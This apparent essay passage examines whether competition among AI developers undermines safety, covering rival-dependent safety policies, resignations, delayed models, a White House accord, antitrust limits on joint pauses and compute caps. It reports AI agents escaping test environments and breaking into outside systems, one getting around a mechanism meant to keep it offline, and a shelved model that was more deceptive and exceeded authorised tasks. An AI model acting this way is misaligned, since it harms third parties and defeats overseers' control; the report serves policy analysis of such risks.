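Publishing only some discoveries could instead speed up rivals, which is the reason Anthropic gave for cutting parts of METR's assessment. Gan notes that delaying publication would restore some of the competition, and that foreign rivals could also use the discoveries.

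Sharing safety research avoids most of these problems. If sharing made each month of safety work 25 percent more productive, the risk in Gan's main scenario would fall from 75 to 66 percent. It would fall to 63 percent if the companies did not respond by racing faster.

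## What have developers done under competitive pressure?

Researchers have used theoretical models and a game played for £2 to study how companies might behave, but AI companies also have a track record. People who fear a race cite weakened promises and resignations, but companies have also held back AI models, which people who trust competition cite in reply.

A case shows that competition has made AI less safe only if it meets three conditions: a company dropped or shortened a safety step, it did so because of a rival, and the change caused harm or added risk. If a company cuts testing from six weeks to two because software now runs the tests, the case meets only the first condition. Cases of restraint need similar checks: whether the company did something it would otherwise have skipped, whether doing so put it at a disadvantage to rivals, and whether the risk fell.

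### Safety rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the company's rules for finding dangerous abilities in its models, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and for deciding what safeguards those models need. In an April 2025 update, OpenAI wrote that if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause.

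OpenAI set four conditions for the adjustment. It would first confirm that the risks had changed. It would also announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

The argument for the clause is reasonable. If an attacker can already get help from a rival's unprotected model, weaker protection on OpenAI's model adds less danger than it otherwise would. But every company can reason this way. Suppose three companies have safeguards of strength 10, and a fourth releases a similar model with safeguards of strength 4. Under a clause like OpenAI's, the other three could all drop to 5 and still be more careful than the fourth, so the least careful company would in effect set the standard for everyone. If the fourth company later strengthened its safeguards, attackers could still use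 the other three weakly protected models until those companies strengthened theirs too.

The clause meets the second condition because it makes a rival's behaviour the reason for weaker safeguards. It does not show that OpenAI has ever weakened any, which its own rules would require it to disclose. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called the framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

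Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Until then, it had promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and wrote that it could not commit to the second list "unilaterally". It blamed a collective action problem, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. According to PC Gamer, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

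An appendix to the policy lists what Anthropic will do in three situations. The first two concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the 2018–2024 pace of AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no rival soon will | Delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
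| Every rival with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong case for its safety | Match or exceed their safety, and delay if necessary |
| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a serious effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The first commitment resembles Armstrong's model, in which a team with a wide lead can be careful. The second resembles Fudenberg and Koh's, in which each firm slows down if the other does. But in the appendix Anthropic doesn't promise to delay when a careless rival is close behind, which is when competitive pressure would be strongest. It also warns that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in.

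Competition explains only part of the rewrite. Anthropic also wrote that fixed lists of safeguards had proved too rigid and that it could not yet specify in detail what future models would need. These are reasons to make the requirements more flexible, but not to make them depend on other companies. Competition seems to be the real reason for that part of the change, and citing it is more flattering than admitting that the old promise had become inconvenient. The old promise was less firm than it sounded, because Anthropic had always been able to revise it if other developers did not make similar commitments.

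It is harder to show that the change added risk. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", which means it weakened the promise in anticipation of what rivals might do. The new policy also requires Anthropic to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and Anthropic aims to have outsiders review these reports. The research group GovAI said in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it was better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments the company would not follow. It also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, which would be the opposite of Amodei's Race to the Top.

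### Shorter reviews and two resignations

In April 2025 The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. These reports support the worry about racing better than a change in wording does, because they concern what the company did with actual models. However, OpenAI's updated framework combined automated tests with in-depth reviews, and automation can save time without making testing less thorough. The length of a review does not show what testers missed or whether OpenAI hurried because of a rival's launch date.

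Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 provides more direct evidence about motives. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, where he worked on *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training a model. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. By Coxon's account, researchers see the dangers but continue because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

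Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied the next day that Coxon was "correct". Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

Coxon's testimony supports the view that fear of rivals keeps people working on AI they consider dangerous, but it includes no example of a safety step that either company dropped. Hubinger's reply points to another problem, since even a company without rivals would have to work out how to align superintelligence. It would probably have more time, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

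David Robinson, who left OpenAI a few weeks later, was better placed to comment on its procedures. According to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese article about his departure, he had led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he blamed the company's culture. He did not think the problem was a missing rule.

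Robinson argued in The Atlantic that OpenAI had succeeded by trial and error, releasing products and improving their safeguards when problems appeared. This approach "guarantees periodic failures", he wrote in a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), and the failures grow as AI becomes more capable. A chatbot's silly answer does little damage before the developer fixes the problem, but an agent that can break into other companies' computers may do more.

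A safety staffer who quit OpenAI wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which use layers of backup so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

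Robinson's account is good evidence that OpenAI took too little care, because he knew its procedures from the inside and could point to a failure in testing. It is weaker evidence that competition was the cause. OpenAI may have hurried from launch to launch to stay ahead of Anthropic and Google, or because trial and error had worked well when its products were less dangerous.

### Models that companies held back

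Companies have also accepted delays. Axios reported that on 7 April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its Claude Mythos model had learned on its own to find and exploit security flaws, including some that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. Anthropic held the model back from general sale and gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could fix their software first. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, June 2026) found that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

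The restriction reduced the risk that criminals would use the model before others had repaired their systems, and it meant giving up some sales. But it lasted only about nine weeks. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model, according to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*.

Limiting sales did not slow Anthropic's research either. Its staff were already using Mythos Preview in March, when they estimated how much more they produced with it. A company can therefore limit sales of its best model while using it to build the next one. Limiting sales protects the public from misuse by customers, but not from the dangers of accelerating AI research.

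In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.

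OpenAI gave up a launch after a failed safety test, while its rivals kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5 in October and Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, before OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. OpenAI's decision is evidence that competition does not always lead developers to launch a model despite a failed safety test.

However, customers also dislike agents that deceive them or exceed their instructions, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to fix these faults, especially after its agents had broken into other companies in July. The case is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that customers loved but that carried a small risk of catastrophe.

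### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the main reasons were to improve the model's alignment and to protect its *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could copy to get the whole model. In a passage reprinted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he added that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision.

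Amodei called a six-week wait "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will wait longer if its progress on safety and security by January is not good enough.

Anthropic kept selling its existing models and continued smaller-scale research while it delayed pretraining its next frontier model, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Amodei expects that research to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. The company also paused general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse, and limited its own use of one such model until it had done more tests. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others.

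Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the six-week training delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5 to 7 percent of the delay. The group's forecasters think this estimate is slightly too low. It is so small largely because research continues during the delay, and Anthropic can use the methods its researchers discover in that time when the training run starts in January.

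Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. The forecasters expect this to matter more than the training delay if Anthropic keeps it up while AI takes over AI research, because the wait would recur with each new model and slow the loop in which AI improves AI. They estimate that it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants lawmakers to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which the forecasters estimate would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

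Amodei's "very substantial" describes the delay in training one model, while Lifland's two to three days is an estimate of the delay to the research that makes later models dangerous. A company can start training a particular model much later without falling far behind in that research. If Lifland is right, the delay gave Anthropic's security and alignment staff six more weeks without slowing its research much. It would then be a sensible precaution, but weak evidence of how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety.

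Investors' reaction also suggests that the delay did Anthropic little harm. Anthropic announced it less than two weeks after its shares began trading, and they rose by roughly 7 percent when the market opened (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The rise may reflect other news, since there had been rumours that weekend of a breakthrough at Anthropic in defeating encryption. But the shares would have been unlikely to rise if investors had thought that the delay would make the company fall behind its competitors.

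Some people doubted that the delay was real. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, one reader suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have used its chips for later stages of training anyway. Outsiders cannot easily rule this out without seeing the original schedule. The staff moves are harder to explain this way, because Anthropic took those people, including several senior leaders, from the teams that make its models more capable.

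### Haste or technical difficulty?

In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments or acted on other people's systems without permission. If the companies skipped precautions because of competition, then competition contributed to actual harm in these incidents, unlike in most of the other cases.

There is some evidence that developers acted in haste. Nolan (2026) reported that after the summer incidents, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and Anthropic for several weeks. If a few weeks of work made it safe to continue, the companies could presumably have done at least part of that work beforehand. Robinson's comparison with nuclear plants also suggests haste, because engineers in other fields have long experience of containing dangerous systems.

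But capable agents are also hard to contain. An agent may find a way out that its testers did not know about, and better agents will find more of them. Similar incidents at both companies, including the one that presents itself as more careful, suggest a common technical problem. Competition could also have contributed, since the companies are competing with each other.

Both explanations are probably partly right. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an advanced agent will stay within its limits, which is a technical problem. But developers choose whether to give such agents the means to do damage before that problem is solved, and competition gives them more to lose by waiting. Measuring how much competition contributed would require knowing which precautions staff proposed before the incidents and why managers turned them down.

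### Which cases show the effect of competition

None of these cases meets all three conditions. The written policies show most clearly that competition was a cause, because OpenAI and Anthropic gave rivals as a reason to promise less. Coxon's resignation supports the same explanation, but it is one person's judgement of his colleagues' motives. The shortened reviews and Robinson's criticism concern what happened in practice, but without other evidence they show only that it coincided with competition.

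The cases of restraint show that companies under pressure can stop for a while, but leave open whether they could stop for long.

| Decision | Approximate length |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pause in summer 2026 | 2 weeks |
| Anthropic's training pause in summer 2026 | Several weeks |
| From the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra to the release of GPT-6.2 Astra | 2 to 6 weeks |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | At least 6 weeks |
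| From the restricted release of Mythos Preview to the general release of Fable 5 | 9 weeks |

None of these periods is much longer than the few months that Amodei says usually separate the leading US companies. Armstrong's model would predict roughly this, since a developer can stay ahead while taking precautions that delay it by less than its lead. A delay long enough for a rival to overtake, perhaps six months or a year, would be a much stronger test.

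The public record is also incomplete in a way that could favour the companies. They have good reason to announce a delay, because it makes them look responsible, but little reason to disclose that they skipped a test. Accounts from employees who resign partly correct for this, but the people who leave tend to be the most worried.

Companies could make it easier to tell whether competition harms safety by publishing how long they tested each model, what the tests found and when they set the release date. If companies regularly shortened testing after a rival announced a launch, and the skipped tests would have caught faults that later caused harm, the case against competition would be strong. If the length of testing depended mainly on what the testers found, that would be good evidence that companies can compete without cutting back on safety.

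## Can limits on the race be made to hold?

A slowdown longer than the few weeks that OpenAI and Anthropic have each accepted alone would probably need a rule that binds every developer near the front, because any company outside it could overtake the rest. The rule would also have to limit the speed of development, since Gan's model suggests that safety audits alone do not slow a race. Outsiders would need a way to check that companies comply, and a company that broke the rule would have to lose more than it gained.

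The less likely inspectors are to catch a violation, the larger the fine must be to deter it. Suppose a company would earn an extra $2 billion by breaking a limit, and inspectors have a one in four chance of catching it. With any fine below $8 billion, the company would still be better off on average breaking the limit. If inspectors caught three violators in four, a fine of about $2.7 billion would be enough.

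### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Their companies have the strongest public models, but no Chinese developer signed.

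The companies agreed to four layers of control. Each will monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and will make sure they do not hack into other systems. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, and so will an independent outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the board will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The signers also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes them as writing, "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps."

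Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, points out that the companies had already adopted several of the accord's practices, and that these do not always work. OpenAI had a mechanism to keep its models off the internet, but the model that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July got around it.

The board committee could still make a difference. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the newspaper had seen emails in which executives called for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. This reporting is stronger evidence of haste than the length of OpenAI's reviews. If staff could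 have taken their warnings directly to independent board members, someone with the power to stop the tests would at least have heard them.

The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves, because it is "very hard" for an outsider to get into such complex models. METR's 11 weeks inside Anthropic suggest that outsiders can learn a good deal if a company lets them in. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but Duball notes that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers. It might therefore be able to punish a signer that falsely claimed in public to follow the accord.

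The signers and their allies disagree about what comes next. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the accord a start, while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", as Basu reported. Londono (2026) welcomes self-regulation in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, but thinks other questions about governing frontier AI remain open.

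The government also has a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, which supports an executive order of 2 June. It has kept the framework confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company follows it. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked Trump to publish it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller AI companies were also unhappy about the secrecy.

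### An agreement among companies

Companies could go further than the accord and agree to slow down together. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked all developers to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no company paused. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that this was because no company could be confident the others would follow. In 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

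American law may forbid AI companies to agree on a joint pause. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But they condemn a few kinds automatically, whatever the reason for them, and these usually include agreements to limit output, such as oil companies agreeing to pump less, which would raise prices for drivers. A joint pause has the same form, because competitors agree to stop developing and releasing products.

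Felstead applies the law to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. If a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer stops work on it, and other developers stop work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger. The legal risk depends on how firmly the developers commit to pausing.

| How companies commit | Antitrust risk | Would the pause hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Each decides for itself under public pressure | Low | Probably not, because rivals may carry on |
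| Each signs a contract with a shared auditor | Medium | Possibly |
| All sign one agreement | High | More likely, if it includes checks and penalties |

A plaintiff in an antitrust case would try to prove that the companies had made an agreement, and the best proof would be the promises, notifications and penalties that make a pause work. Courts may not accept safety as an excuse. In 1978 an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheaper engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks courts might be more sympathetic when the danger is catastrophic, but a company's lawyers would still have to plan for years of litigation and damages of three times the harm.

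Chatbot subscribers filed the first lawsuit on 18 September 2026. They sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). The claim looks weak by the reasoning in Felstead's June article, because companies that decide separately have not agreed to anything. It would be much stronger if the plaintiffs found that the companies had privately promised each other to slow down.

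Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. The best argument for a waiver is that companies now have legal reasons to avoid even discussing the most useful precaution. The best argument against it is that the few companies that dominate AI could use safety talks to keep prices high or new competitors out. Felstead therefore wants a narrow mechanism with conditions, not a general exemption.

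Most antitrust experts who answered a question for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) also opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would help modestly by telling companies when federal officials are likely to sue, but it does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, such as the subscribers. A law requiring developers to slow down would largely remove the antitrust risk, because companies would be obeying the law rather than conspiring.

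Companies might also be able to slow down without an agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm holds back because it sees its rival doing the same. Antitrust law generally lets a company react to what its competitors do in public. If outside evaluators published whether each developer had slowed down, the others could respond without making a deal. But nothing would stop a company from speeding up again, and in the model, companies hold back only when they consider the danger to themselves large enough.

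### A speed limit in law

In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory testing of frontier models, including for the risks of automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In November Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
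2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. Companies would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.
5. Government would pace development by blocking models that reach certain levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match.

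The government could also stop a company from training a model, using it internally or releasing it if the risk to the public was unacceptable. The accord lacks such a penalty. For a company that earns billions of dollars a month from its newest models, a blocked release could hurt more than most fines.

The waiting period is the most specific limit on speed. It is meant to prevent what Amodei calls "full" recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successor, which builds the next one, without people taking part or understanding the result. He suggests 60 to 90 days at first, and a regulator could lengthen it. Companies could still use AI for routine tasks such as writing code to filter data.

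A waiting period would set by law the minimum generation time that, by Ord's proof, rules out infinitely fast progress.

| Wait before a model may do AI research | Most generations in a year | Improvement if each is twice as good as the last |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | 67 million times |
| 30 days | 12 | 4,096 times |
| 60 days | 6 | 64 times |
| 90 days | 4 | 16 times |

*Limits set by the wait alone, as if building a model took no time*

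In practice, each step could be much larger than a doubling, because a company can keep doing research with its older models during the wait. This is partly why the AI Futures Project expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to delay full automation of AI research by only about two months.

Even that estimate is generous because, as Lifland explains, it assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could release ten small upgrades and argue that none was significant. A regulator could close this gap by comparing each upgrade with the last model that completed the wait.

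If the rule applied only to models more capable than anything rivals had, it would hold back the leader while the others caught up. That could reduce safety, because teams with smaller leads take fewer precautions in Armstrong's model. Applying the wait to each company's own new models would avoid most of this problem.

Evaluators inside a company could check compliance by looking at which models its researchers use. Blocking models that are too dangerous would be harder, because someone has to judge how dangerous they are. Lifland doubts that regulators can avoid disputed judgements while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He would still give the government the power to block models, because he trusts companies even less to weigh risks to the public against their own benefits.

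Regulators would also need to know when to lengthen the wait, and Chan and colleagues' proposal for reporting on AI research could help them decide. Companies could report the share of research that AI does with little supervision (Anthropic's figure is 26 percent) and how quickly the computing power needed for a fixed task is falling. Such reports alone would not slow anyone down. Companies would have to give the government some details in confidence, such as those that Anthropic cut from METR's assessment.

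### Three bills in Congress

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals on frontier AI, and none had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how much they would require before anything goes wrong.

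Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before they release an advanced model. That requirement would delay sales, but unless the law also covered internal use, a company could still use an unreleased model for its own research, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to Amodei's proposal. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Of the three, it addresses the problem of a race most fully, at least among companies subject to American law.

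However, most of the draft's measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028. By Amodei's January 2026 estimate, AI might already be building its next generation by itself by then, so the speed limit could take effect after the development it is meant to control. In June Amodei described political institutions as slow, comparing them to Treebeard in *The Lord of the Rings*.

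The politics are difficult too. Trump opposes federal legislation, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto. On the day of the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). House Speaker Mike Johnson said technology had already made an earlier House report on AI policy obsolete.

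Until Congress acts, penalties come mainly from courts and state law. OpenAI faces a class action in California over the Hugging Face break-in, which the plaintiffs say violated a state law on computer access. None of the three federal proposals would override stronger state laws. Amodei wants those laws to remain in force, and Mowshowitz agrees about frontier AI but would accept a single national rule on matters such as labelling AI-generated content.

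### What limits could cost

Any limit could delay useful products, but how much harm that does depends on what the limit covers. Under Amodei's waiting period, a company could sell a new model to hospitals at once, provided the model met the other safety requirements. The company would have to wait only before using it to build the next model. Patients would still lose something, because the next model would come out a few months later than it otherwise would have.

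Limits may also protect the companies that are already ahead. If audits cost $50 million a year, they would take half the revenue of a start-up with $100 million in sales, but less than 0.1% of Anthropic's current annualized revenue. Lawmakers can avoid much of this problem by exempting small developers. A start-up that can train a frontier model will already be spending billions on chips, so $50 million will matter much less to it.

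The objection is harder to answer when the leading companies write the rules. Karpf asks why the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and points out that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. This is a good reason to have a public regulator set the pace, under published rules that smaller companies can challenge, but a weaker reason to have no limit, because the leading companies would then still decide how fast everyone goes.

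Developers might also move abroad. A law can still cover some of them by applying to every company that sells AI in the US, and large data centres are hard to relocate quickly. But the law cannot slow a Chinese company that sells nothing in the US, which could keep improving its AI while American developers waited.

### Limits that include China

Export controls might protect the US lead for a while, but Lifland thinks Amodei relies too much on a domestic slowdown. Lifland expects the safety work to take many years, even with AI's help, so American companies could use up their lead before the work is finished. They would then have to speed up again or let China pass them.

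The US and China have agreed on very little so far. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reported that Xi said AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity.

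A channel like this doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI. It could still prevent a disaster if one country's AI agent broke into the other's power grid and both sides needed to know quickly whether the attack was deliberate. Limits would need a separate agreement and a way to detect cheating, as was the case with the hotline that the US and the Soviet Union set up in 1963.

### Counting chips

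Computing power is the easiest part of AI development to check because it depends on chips, which are physical objects and can't be copied in minutes the way software can. A few factories make nearly all of the most advanced chips, so manufacturers could keep a register of where each one goes. Large data centres use as much electricity as a city and are visible in satellite images.

The AI Futures Project favours a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. A cap avoids arguments about how dangerous a particular model is, but inspectors would have to know what the chips are doing. Servers could keep records of their work, and inspectors could rerun a random sample to check the results. This would make large training runs fairly hard to hide, but automated research would be easier to hide because an AI agent writing code for its own developer looks much like one writing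 code for a customer. Inspectors would probably need access to the people and records inside each company, which neither government is likely to grant the other readily.

Hidden chips are another problem, and they matter more as the cap gets tighter. Suppose a country owns 100 data centres of equal size, declares 95 and secretly uses the other five for AI research.

| Share of declared computing power allowed for research | Research capacity declared | Real research capacity |
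|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5 | 52.5 |
| 10% | 9.5 | 14.5 |
| 1% | 0.95 | 5.95 |

*Measured in data centres, with invented figures*

Cheating gives the country about 11 percent more research capacity than it admits to under the loosest cap, and more than six times what it admits to under the tightest. A cap that nearly stopped AI research would therefore need much better inspections than one that halved it. The two countries might have to start with a loose cap and tighten it as they got better at finding hidden chips.
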